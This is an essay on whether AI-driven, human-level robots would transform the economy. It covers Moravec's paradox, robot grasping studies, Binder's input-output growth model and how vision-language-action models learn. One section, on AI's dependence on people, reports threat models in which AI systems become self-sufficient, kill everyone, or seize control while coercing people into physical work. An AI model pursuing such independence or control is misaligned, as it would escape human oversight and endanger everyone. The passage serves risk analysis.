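# AI and robotics: would human-level robots be a practical turning point?

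## What has AI changed in robots, and what would "human-level" mean?

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) defines a robot as a powered mechanism that has at least two programmable axes and some autonomy, and that moves within its surroundings to perform a task. The definition covers factory arms, wheeled warehouse carriers and humanoids, which are roughly human-shaped, with two arms and usually two legs. VerWey (2026) notes in *Physical AI* that it excludes software, drones and self-driving cars.

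For most of the past half-century, engineers programmed robots' movements in advance. In recent years they have begun to use learned policies instead, which are neural networks trained on data to map what a robot senses to the movements it makes. This change has revived an old expectation that sufficiently capable AI will lead to robots that can do most human physical work, and that the economy will change as a result. Sceptics answer that problems with touch, training data, hardware and reliability will delay such robots for many years.

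### Programmed and learned movement

An industrial arm usually has six or seven motors, roughly one per joint. Each joint gives it one degree of freedom, meaning one independent way to move. Six degrees of freedom are in principle enough to bring a gripper to any point within reach at any angle. A humanoid has 20 to 30.

A technician usually programs the arm by using a handheld controller, called a teach pendant, to move it to each position it will need and store that position, according to the trade association AMT. *Traditional robot programming vs AI & machine vision*, a post by a welding-robot company on IFR's site, gives a time of an hour and 35 minutes to program just three weld seams this way. IFR's general secretary, Susanne Bieller, says programming and integration make up 50 to 70% of the cost of a robot application.

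The arm then repeats the stored motion thousands or millions of times, which works well on an assembly line. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that a fixed arm repeatedly meets nearly identical conditions, so methods tuned to the common case beat more expensive general ones. According to the research group Epoch AI, the large majority of industrial robots still follow scripted routines or a remote operator.

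Loose parts in a bin are hard for a robot to pick up because each lies at a different angle. *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mercedes-Benz and several German research institutes, compared two ways of doing it on three car parts. The established way uses the part's CAD model, a digital 3D drawing on which a person has marked possible grasps. Software finds a part in the camera image and works out its position and orientation. The arm then uses the best marked grasp that would not hit the bin or a neighbouring part. Marking the grasps took an experienced user 30 to 45 minutes for each type of part. The robot can't pick up an unfamiliar object in the bin, because the software has no drawing or marked grasps for it.

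The learned alternative needs neither a drawing nor marks. A network called Contact-GraspNet takes the 3D points measured by a depth camera. For each of 2,048 points, it predicts how to turn the gripper and how wide to open it, and gives the grasp a confidence score. Engineers instead have to supply many example grasps on other objects, which here came from a dataset of 75 objects in dense heaps. They also set a few constants by hand, such as how far past the surface the fingertips should reach. The training included none of the three car parts. Roboticists call such a test zero-shot, but the term always needs a qualifier, because the object may be new even when the network has been trained extensively on the task.

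Contact-GraspNet only chooses the grasp, and ordinary software moves the arm. A full learned policy also produces the movement, using camera images and often a verbal instruction, so a person can ask for the blue bottle without first supplying a drawing of it. *Seg2Grasp* (2026), which describes a suction-gripping system, argues that end-to-end methods, in which a single network goes from image to action, still generalise badly to unfamiliar objects and arrangements. Its system uses separate modules to find objects, choose a grip and classify what the gripper picks up.

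Manipulation means handling objects with hands or grippers, as in picking from a bin, while locomotion means moving about. Much of the data for learned manipulation comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the arm's movements. People also teleoperate robots simply to get a job done. Training usually begins with pretraining on large, varied data and ends with fine-tuning on a smaller set for one task or one robot. Engineers hope pretraining will lead to transfer, meaning that a skill still works when the place, object, task or robot changes.

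### Moravec's paradox

Around 1965, as Moravec recalled in his 1984 essay, researchers connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers more powerful than the ones that had already handled chess, geometry and calculus. They placed bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop, and with luck, the arm found one and grabbed it.

Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had a billion years of evolution to refine their senses and movements, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only seems hard because people are new to it. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) estimated that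 a computer would need over a billion instructions per second to match the edge and motion detection in a human retina. For decades, the computers in research robots managed about one million.

However, evolution cannot have stored the skills themselves in the genome. Erdil (2024) pointed out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the human genome holds a few hundred megabytes, while the connections in a brain hold something like 100 terabytes. Evolution could refine the body, some instincts and the method by which a brain learns. Erdil inferred that AI should take over a task early if evolution has put little pressure on it and developers can gather far more training data for it than a person encounters in a lifetime. He explained that this pattern surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much people differ in their ability to do it. Loading a dishwasher,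 for example, looks easy because nearly everyone can do it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he writes that nobody has tested it and that it may be an artefact of what researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices). Anyone who ignores these will see a neat inverse relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for computers. Recognising objects in pictures was a stock example of the paradox until deep learning solved the problem around 2012.

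Narayanan's warning against treating the paradox as a law is sound, because the paradox doesn't predict when anything will happen. But it has done better than Narayanan allows as a rough ordering of what AI would master first. Erdil put mathematics and software engineering ahead of plumbing and car repair. In August 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) described AI systems that were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies who had largely stopped writing their own code. This evidence counts against Narayanan's claim, from early the same year, that AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

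The evolutionary story fails to explain the order in which robots have acquired physical skills. Walking is far older than handling crockery, so by that account it should be harder to copy. Yet by early 2026 humanoids could finish half marathons, and robots from the Chinese company Unitree had performed a synchronised martial arts routine at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing, as Understanding AI reported. VerWey, writing in the same month as the gala, still judged that humanoids could not handle tasks requiring dexterity.

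Erdil's point about data explains this better. In a simulator a robot can practise thousands of times faster than in the physical world, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Walking and backflips suit simulation because they depend mostly on the robot's own body, whose masses and joints the maker knows exactly, and on feet meeting a firm floor. A sink full of dishes is harder to simulate. The plates are wet and breakable, they lean on one another, every kitchen has different ones, and fingers make and break contact at many points at once. Small errors in simulated friction or softness add up to a dropped plate. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. The problem is worse because most robots have little sense of touch, while a person can find one shirt in a crammed gym bag by feel alone.

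The lag may be shorter than it looked. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, tired of seeing robots box and dance, proposed 15 chores as a better test, including folding an inside-out T-shirt and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. He expected them to take years. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. This is evidence that such chores are within reach, though it doesn't show how often attempts fail.

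### Two claims about bodies and intelligence

Embodied intelligence is the ability to perceive, decide and act through a physical body. The word "embodied" is used for two separate claims. One is the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence needs a body, and the other is that a body needs general intelligence to be useful for more than a few set jobs.

The case for the embodiment hypothesis begins with animals. Moravec observed in 1984 that octopuses and vertebrates, which both move about, became clever independently, while clams, which are molluscs like the octopus, stay put and have stayed simple. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, cite a 1963 experiment with pairs of kittens on a carousel. Both kittens in a pair received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement developed normal vision. The three authors conclude that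 an AI system must also learn by acting and seeing what happens. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that a sentence gives one interpretation of a scene and leaves most of it out. For example, even the claim that a banana of a certain shade is ripe depends on somebody having eaten one.

The main objection to the hypothesis is that models without bodies produced the proofs and the software. Tan and Jaiswal partly answer this by arguing that anyone who dismisses motor control as "mere robotics" could dismiss vision and language on the same grounds, and that only long success in the uncontrolled physical world would convince most researchers that a machine is generally intelligent. But this shifts the question from what intelligence requires to what people will agree to call intelligent. Paolo and his co-authors define embodiment broadly enough to include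 a network router that learns from its traffic. By that standard, a program that edits files and checks the results probably qualifies too, and the hypothesis no longer has much to do with robots.

The prospects for human-level robots depend on the converse claim. A machine that cleaned hotel rooms well would matter just as much if the embodiment hypothesis were false. Binder argues that for most jobs, the missing part has been control. Industrial arms have exceeded human precision and force for over half a century, but they "could neither see nor think". Human operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery, which shows that machines can do skilled work under competent control.

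A general AI model may not be enough on its own. Anthropic found that a chat model with no robotics training can sometimes walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove. But no current model can control a humanoid except through a pretrained policy.

### Five measures of "human-level"

A human-level robot can do most physical jobs people do, at comparable reliability and cost, without retraining for each place. The definition has five parts, and an evaluator can measure each separately.

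| Part | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Range of tasks | The share of human physical tasks that one robot can do |
| Reliability | The success rate (the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task by a stated criterion), and the time between interventions (moments when a person must correct, rescue or take over from the robot) |
| Speed | Time per finished task, against an experienced worker |
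| Transfer | How far the success rate falls when the place, object, task or robot is new |
| Cost per hour of work | Spending on the machine, its upkeep and its supervision, for each hour of human work it replaces |

A robot can do very well on one of these and badly on the next. In the Mercedes-Benz bins, the CAD-based system succeeded on 229 of 231 grasps, or 99.1%, but it cleared only 50.9% of the parts before getting stuck, mostly because no marked grasp could reach the rest without a collision. The learned system transferred to the new parts well enough to empty every bin, but only 45.6% of its grasps held, and it needed 503 attempts to lift 150 pieces of the most awkward part. The comparison of grasp rates slightly favors the CAD-based system, because it stopped before the hardest grasps. A factory would prefer the CAD-based system if its main concern were dropped parts, and the learned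 system if it were calls for human help. Töper and colleagues then combined the two, using the learned system as a fallback. With hand-marked grasps to start from, the combined system emptied every bin, and on average 84 to 92% of its grasps succeeded, depending on the part. Each use of the fallback added about 2.4 seconds.

Reliability also has to be judged over months, not just in a trial. Moravec reported in 2000 that customers routinely sent back mobile robots that got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs after a month of flawless operation, though they would forgive a failure every six months. Some robots of the time ran faultlessly for years, but only on prearranged routes. Their reliability barely transferred to other conditions, and even a shifted bar code could confuse them. Long tasks are harder still because errors accumulate. If a chore has 20 steps and each independently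 succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chore succeeds about 82% of the time.

Cost per hour depends on all the rest. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes human speed and no supervision. At a third of human speed, the robot does $10 worth of work an hour and needs eighteen weeks to earn back its price. If it also fails so often that a person paid $30 an hour must watch every three robots, supervision costs $10 per robot per hour, which cancels out the value of the work, so the robot never pays for itself.

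## Why might human-level robots be a turning point?

Cheap robots are useful to their owners, but they would transform the economy only if factories could produce ever more of them and everything they need. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead to this. By AGI, he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. His argument has four premises.

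1. An AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Remote jobs include animation and mechanical engineering, so doing all of them takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.
2. Existing hardware is good enough, as remotely controlled machines already show.
3. Machine labour will be cheap. Robots use much the same parts as cars, and the price of a given level of AI falls every year.
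4. Human labour is what limits physical production. Nobody gains from a second factory without people to staff it.

Binder concludes that robots and factories could build more robots and factories without waiting for people, and that physical output could then double roughly every year.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is also conditional, since Binder says today's AI is not close to AGI and reports that he failed to automate his own job. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes such forecasts for assuming that a superintelligent AI would solve robotics, without specifying what it would have to solve. The third premise matters less than it seems to. When Binder assumes that both the robots and their computing are ten times as expensive, the doubling time rises only from 1.2 years to 2.1.

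Economists who doubt the conclusion can still accept something like the fourth premise. The podcast Justified Posteriors describes a model co-written by Konrad Kording that splits the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In that model, output levels off even if AI grows without limit, because the physical sector doesn't keep up. If that is right, capable robots matter more than further gains in AI that stays inside computers.

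### How Binder gets a doubling every year

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief began recording what each industry buys from every other. The US government now compiles these records, called input-output tables, from business surveys. The latest detailed set, for 2017, covers about 400 industries. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses these tables in four steps.

1. Read off each industry's recipe, meaning how many cents' worth of steel, electricity and so on go into a dollar's worth of cars.
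2. Add the buildings and equipment each industry needs for a dollar of yearly output, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots at $30,000 each and with rented computing.
4. Assume that people consume nothing and all spare output goes into new capacity. Then find the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together.

A single imaginary industry that makes machines out of machines can illustrate the last step. Suppose that for every dollar's worth it produces in a year, it uses 40 cents' worth as materials and 10 cents' worth to replace worn-out equipment. That leaves 50 cents' worth for expansion. Capacity then grows by 50% a year if a dollar of yearly output needs a dollar's worth of equipment, or by 25% if it needs two dollars' worth.

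Binder solves the same problem for all the industries at once, with the equation *x = Ax + Dx + gKx*. The left side, *x*, lists what every industry produces. The right side adds up what that output is used for: materials (*A*), replacements for worn-out capital (*D*) and new capital (*K* times the growth rate, *g*). The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible *g* and the mix of industries that achieves it. For the United States, that mix contains far more heavy industry than today's economy. Machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%.

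If factories run for as many hours as American plants do now, the growth rate *g* is 0.56 a year, which doubles output in 1.2 years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital. Binder did a simpler version of this calculation for 18 rich countries and found mostly similar rates.

The following doubling times come from the growth rates in his series. Each row adds a complication to the one above it.

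| Assumption | Plants at today's hours | Plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing replace all workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes 1 month to enter use, and buildings 6 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Construction lags matter more in this economy than in today's. A factory that takes two years to build ties up steel and machinery that could have more than doubled in that time. Binder counts only half of the building time as lag, because materials arrive in stages. With plants running day and night, output would double in 18 months even if the average wait were two years for buildings and six months for equipment. That figure does not account for costlier mining.

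Consumption slows growth more. Binder's article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, roughly the result of halving the day-and-night rate in the first row. Adding lags and costlier mining raises the figure to over two years. Doubling "every year" is therefore close to a best case for present-day methods, and two to three years is a fairer summary. That is still very fast, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double. Later in the series, Binder lets production methods change to suit robots, and the doubling time in *The AI Industrial Explosion* falls to four to eight months, though with more guesswork.

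All of these figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output takes about four years to double after full automation and about two more to double again.

The calculation gives a maximum speed rather than a forecast. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

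The method can also miss bottlenecks, because it assumes that investors can scale up each industry in proportion, given enough inputs. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that leading-edge chips might not scale that way, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital, but he conceded that the tables could hide such a bottleneck inside a larger sector. Chips are a serious candidate, because a shortage could delay everything that depends on them, even if they are a small share of spending.

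Another reader asked who would buy all this output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings. Beyond that, growth at the maximum rate needs another motive, which Binder expects to come from competition between countries and between companies.

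### Changes that could come before the robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories without human help. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines assemble almost any structure, including copies of themselves.

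In the first stage, a warehouse worker or electrician might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI watches and gives advice. Forethought estimates that this could make average workers about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm are about twice as productive as the average. AI management could triple productivity again, since top firms are three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who take up manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones would add another factor of two. Multiplied together, these gains come to 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

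That estimate is probably too high. Part of top firms' lead may come from better workers, so the multiplication may count the same advantage twice. Top firms may also have newer machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Producing ten times as much would also take far more steel and electricity. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the tenfold rise could come "within a few years", but in Binder's model, quadrupling electricity output takes about six years, even with robots doing all the work.

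Even a doubling would be a very large change, though, and it would not require capable robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person" and predicts that AI will manage the human workers who build better ones. On this account, AI would have already changed the economy by the time human-level robots arrived.

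For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. One of its two methods starts with US manufacturing, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of capital. At that rate, factories could reproduce their own capital in about two years. Forethought shortens this because it expects robots to work at night and AI to run the plants better. The result agrees with Binder's, but it isn't independent support, since Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the method. The note's estimate also varies, and its appendix ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years".

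Forethought expects growth to speed up after that, because robots get cheaper to make as factories make more of them. It guesses that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. It estimates the final speed by comparison with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that anything so fast could also make steel beams and power stations, so the third stage remains speculative.

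### Tasks that machines can't do

Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how many by using a US government database of work activities to break down the jobs that a self-expanding industrial economy would need. He finds that more than half of the tasks either disappear or, like paperwork and coordination, need no body. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cranes, and 8% involve inspecting things and reading instruments. The remaining 33% require a body that can move about and use its hands.

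About half of this hands-on work is in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit a machine. Another 32% is outdoor work, and 18% is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers especially hard because every breakdown is different. He guesses that if engineers had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of tasks, such as threading floppy cables through equipment and fastening parts by feel where no camera can see.

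Binder replies that people can do whatever is left. If one task in 20 still needs a person, workers who have lost the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. The arithmetic is right, but this works only if the freed workers are in the right place and know what to do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work needs that person in Chile. AI could tell workers what to do, though this would help less with work that depends on touch.

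Many economists give much more weight to the tasks that machines can't yet do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied this idea and projected output just 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts at least 30%, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation.

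The two sides are partly measuring different things. Jones looks at growth in the whole economy, including services such as childcare that people may always want from other people. Binder counts physical goods, and a shortage of childcare workers doesn't slow their production. Where the two do conflict, the issue is how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a rival model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. Economic theory alone can't settle the disagreement, so settling it will also take evidence about what robots can do.

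### Diffusion, regulation and factory work

New machines often spread slowly even when they work. Lee visited the sidewalk delivery company Starship six years before the debate and thought its robots were about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspects that some mix of repairs, upkeep and thin profits slowed their spread. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) defends the wider view that AI is a normal technology, but allows that a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, could overturn that view.

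Binder answers that slow diffusion would delay the explosion by a few years but not prevent it, and that such a delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AGI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because they can adapt to an existing workplace. This second reply depends on how capable the robots are. Starship's robots can only carry deliveries, so they are weak evidence about machines that could also repair one another. But if robots need frequent repair by people, they will spread at the pace Lee describes.

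An earlier failure partly supports Binder's view. In the 1980s General Motors tried to run a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, without any workers. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, the robots couldn't tell one car model from another or fit bumpers, and the company eventually shut the plant. These were largely failures of perception and control, which Binder expects AI to fix. But the project also ran far over budget, and better perception doesn't guarantee a profit.

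Binder thinks governments will slow the process with regulation but struggle to stop it. If one US state bans the robots, factories can move to another, and a country that abstains risks falling behind a rival with a much larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. This argument is persuasive for steel and machinery, which manufacturers can make almost anywhere and ship, but weaker for advanced chips. Cotra notes that AI companies depend heavily on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. A few governments acting together could use that dependence to hold back everyone else, at least for some years.

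Another doubt is whether factories need more dexterous machines. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, set out the view that manufacturers have already divided their work into repetitive tasks for specialised machines and cognitive tasks for people, leaving few bottlenecks in manual dexterity. On this view, better robot hands would be useful but not transformative. They also give the counterargument that cheaper, more general robots could bring automation to small firms that can't afford a custom assembly line.

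If the first view is right, it is evidence against human-level robots being the turning point, but it barely weakens Binder's conclusion, because an AI that took over the cognitive tasks would remove the last people from the production line. Binder's figures suggest the view is overstated, though. A third of the tasks in his industrial economy are hands-on, and half of those are factory work, so about one task in six still has to be done by hand in a factory.

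### A threshold or a slope?

The arithmetic of the tasks left to people suggests that the effect of robots would grow faster and faster as they approach human level, rather than begin only when they reach it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for AI research that comes from models of economic growth and also fits Binder's case. If machines do a share *a* of the tasks in unlimited amounts and people do the rest, output can rise to at most [1/(1 − *a*)]^(1/(1 − *σ*)) times what people could produce alone. Here *σ* measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. It lies between 0, where tasks come in fixed proportions, and 1.

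If *σ* is 0, automating half of the tasks can at most double output. Automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold, 95% 20-fold, as in Binder's example, and 99% a hundredfold. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the limit, just as going from nothing to half does, and the limit disappears only at 100%. A higher *σ* raises the limit, so Binder's factor of 20 is conservative.

As a rough estimate, if AI took over everything in Binder's industrial economy except the 33% of tasks that need a mobile body and hands, output could rise about threefold before labour ran short. Further growth would require robots to do manual work, or people to move in from other parts of the economy.

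Actual output would rise more smoothly than the limit, because machines take time to build. Binder thinks that if AGI arrives in 2036, millions of robots could already be at work, and the takeoff would continue growth that was already quite fast. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, likewise expect robots that build robots to matter only after companies have deployed many capable ones. It may still be hard to predict when growth will be fastest. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

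Cotra names three milestones in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines could produce anything at all without people. No major industry has reached adequacy; tractors, for example, can't grow food without people. At parity, an industry would lose more output if it lost its machines than if it lost its people and AI systems had to fill in for them. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output, as it now does in chess, where a human partner slows the computer down. A robot that met the five measures of human level would probably bring many industries close to parity. Supremacy is harder to reach because people must have become a hindrance even in unusual cases.

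### AI's dependence on people

Aside from growth, some writers on AI risk care about robots because robots could let AI systems keep running without people. Today, people run the power stations, mine the quartz, make the chips and repair the data centres that AI systems need. An AI that killed everyone now would soon lose its electricity. Cotra watches for what she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough chips, factories and robots to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

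Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to map that work and track how the number falls. An AI that needs millions of people needs something like a functioning society, but one that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand could manage with people who helped it willingly or under coercion.

Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median guess is 50 years. Lee points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's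 example counts strongly against a sudden takeover of the plants by an AI that had never worked in one. It is weaker if robots take over the jobs gradually, because they would record what they did along the way.

AI systems' dependence on human labour is only a partial safeguard. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves, but that they might take control of the world earlier and leave people to do the physical work. AI could also cause serious harm without robots. Jones points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can be very damaging, for example when someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

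Binder sees a similar dependence inside countries. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that full automation could put every government in that position.

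## How does a learned policy turn camera images into movement?

Robots' ability to take over the hands-on third of the tasks in Binder's industrial economy depends largely on the software that controls them. A leading design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that this lets the model apply knowledge from the web to physical control. A robot may then respond correctly to the word "colander" even if no robot recording includes one.

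### From an instruction to joint commands

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA from Physical Intelligence that takes instructions of this kind. Its robots have two six-jointed arms with grippers, four cameras, a wheeled base and a lift that raises the torso, which together make 18 or 19 degrees of freedom. The robot repeats these steps:

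1. The cameras take pictures, and sensors measure the joint angles, the gripper openings, the height of the lift and the speed of the base.
2. Software cuts each picture into small patches and turns every patch, word and sensor reading into tokens, which are units that the network can process.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, processes the tokens and writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the cup".
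4. A smaller set of parameters, called the action expert, uses the pictures and the subtask to output target positions for the joints, 50 for each second of movement.
5. A simple controller drives each motor towards its target.

The robot runs step 3 less often than step 4. The policy can be written as π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*), where *o* is the observations, *ℓ* is the instruction, *s* is the subtask, *a* is the actions, and the vertical bar means "given". The instruction affects the actions only through the subtask. If the model mistakenly writes "pick up the plate", the robot will reach for the plate, however good its motor skills are. Engineers can read the subtask to find out which part went wrong.

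The controller in step 5 works like a damped spring. It pushes a joint harder the further the joint is from its target and resists fast movement so that the arm doesn't overshoot. Black and colleagues use no separate software to plan a path or check for collisions, so this robot avoids the tap only if its policy has learned to steer around it. With the Mercedes-Benz bins, by contrast, ordinary software rejected any grasp that would hit the bin.

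Most VLAs also have no memory and receive only the current pictures, so if the arm blocks the cameras' view of the cup, the policy has no information about where the cup is. Processing a long history of pictures takes a lot of computing, and Kadam and Parsa note that a policy trained on long histories can learn to rely on cues that merely accompany the right action. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a 2026 successor to π0.5 that receives up to six earlier pictures from each camera, taken a second apart.

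### Imitation and its errors

A VLA learns mainly by copying people who teleoperate robots, a method called imitation learning. Each moment in a recording pairs what the sensors measured with what the operator did next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to make the operators' actions as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log π*θ*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) over all the recordings.

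This objective measures how closely the policy's actions match the operator's, so it measures success at the task only indirectly. A five-millimetre deviation counts the same when the gripper is crossing empty space as when it is closing on a cup's handle, where it could knock the cup over.

Small errors also compound. A skilled operator keeps the gripper lined up with the cup, so the recordings contain few pictures from two centimetres off course. If the robot drifts that far, the policy's input no longer resembles its training data, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the robot drifts further.

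*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a limit, proved earlier by Ross and Bagnell, on how many mistakes a policy that imitates a demonstrator can make. If the policy errs at an average rate *p* in the situations that the demonstrator encountered, it can make up to *T*²*p* mistakes on average over a task of *T* steps.

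In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step and the robot can never recover. If a 100-step task has an average error rate of 0.1% per step, concentrating the errors on the first step means a 10% chance of an error there. That error would ruin all 100 steps, so the robot loses 10 steps on average. In a 200-step task with the same error rate, the chance is 20% and the average loss is 40 steps, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. The earlier example of a 20-step chore left this effect out because it assumed that each step succeeds or fails independently.

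Real tasks often leave more room to recover from mistakes, since a robot that misses the cup can try again. Ross and colleagues show that the gap between the policy's performance and the demonstrator's can grow only in proportion to the length of the task. This requires the policy to have a low error rate in the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes, and a competent demonstrator to be able to correct any mistake within a few steps.

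Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to achieve that low error rate. The policy runs, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, and engineers add these examples to the data and retrain the policy. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. In a version for robots, a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong, and the corrections become training data.

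DAgger can't help with every task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can prevent error from growing quadratically with task length in the worst case, even if it can consult an expert at every step. How much DAgger helps therefore depends largely on whether the robot can undo its mistakes. It can pick up a towel it has dropped, but it can't restore a glass it has broken.

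Training on varied data is another partial remedy. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) pretrained π0, an earlier VLA, on large, mixed-quality data and then fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations. They reasoned that clean data contains too few mistakes to teach a robot how to recover from them, while lower-quality data alone doesn't teach it to work efficiently.

### Two ways to output a movement

A language model picks words from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a joint can move to any angle in its range. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) got around this by turning movements into words. Google DeepMind's model, the first VLA, described each movement with eight whole numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, one for its opening, and one for whether the task was finished. For every number except the last, the range of possible values was divided into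 256 equal bins. If a range covered 20 centimetres of movement, each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide.

The network wrote these numbers one after another, as it would write a sentence, so the engineers could train it on robot recordings and web data together, using the same method. The largest version, which had 55 billion parameters and ran on cloud computers, produced only one to three movements a second. Kadam and Parsa add that separate bins for each dimension work poorly for fast, dexterous motion. A later scheme called FAST compresses a whole sequence of movements into fewer tokens, which makes training up to five times faster.

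A network can instead output the joint positions directly, which is even faster, but it then tends to average the different ways operators did the task. Suppose half of the operators picked up the cup by its handle and half by its rim. A network trained to minimise squared error would aim between the two and grasp neither. According to Kadam and Parsa, direct prediction suits fine-tuning on narrow tasks, perhaps because operators tend to do such tasks in much the same way.

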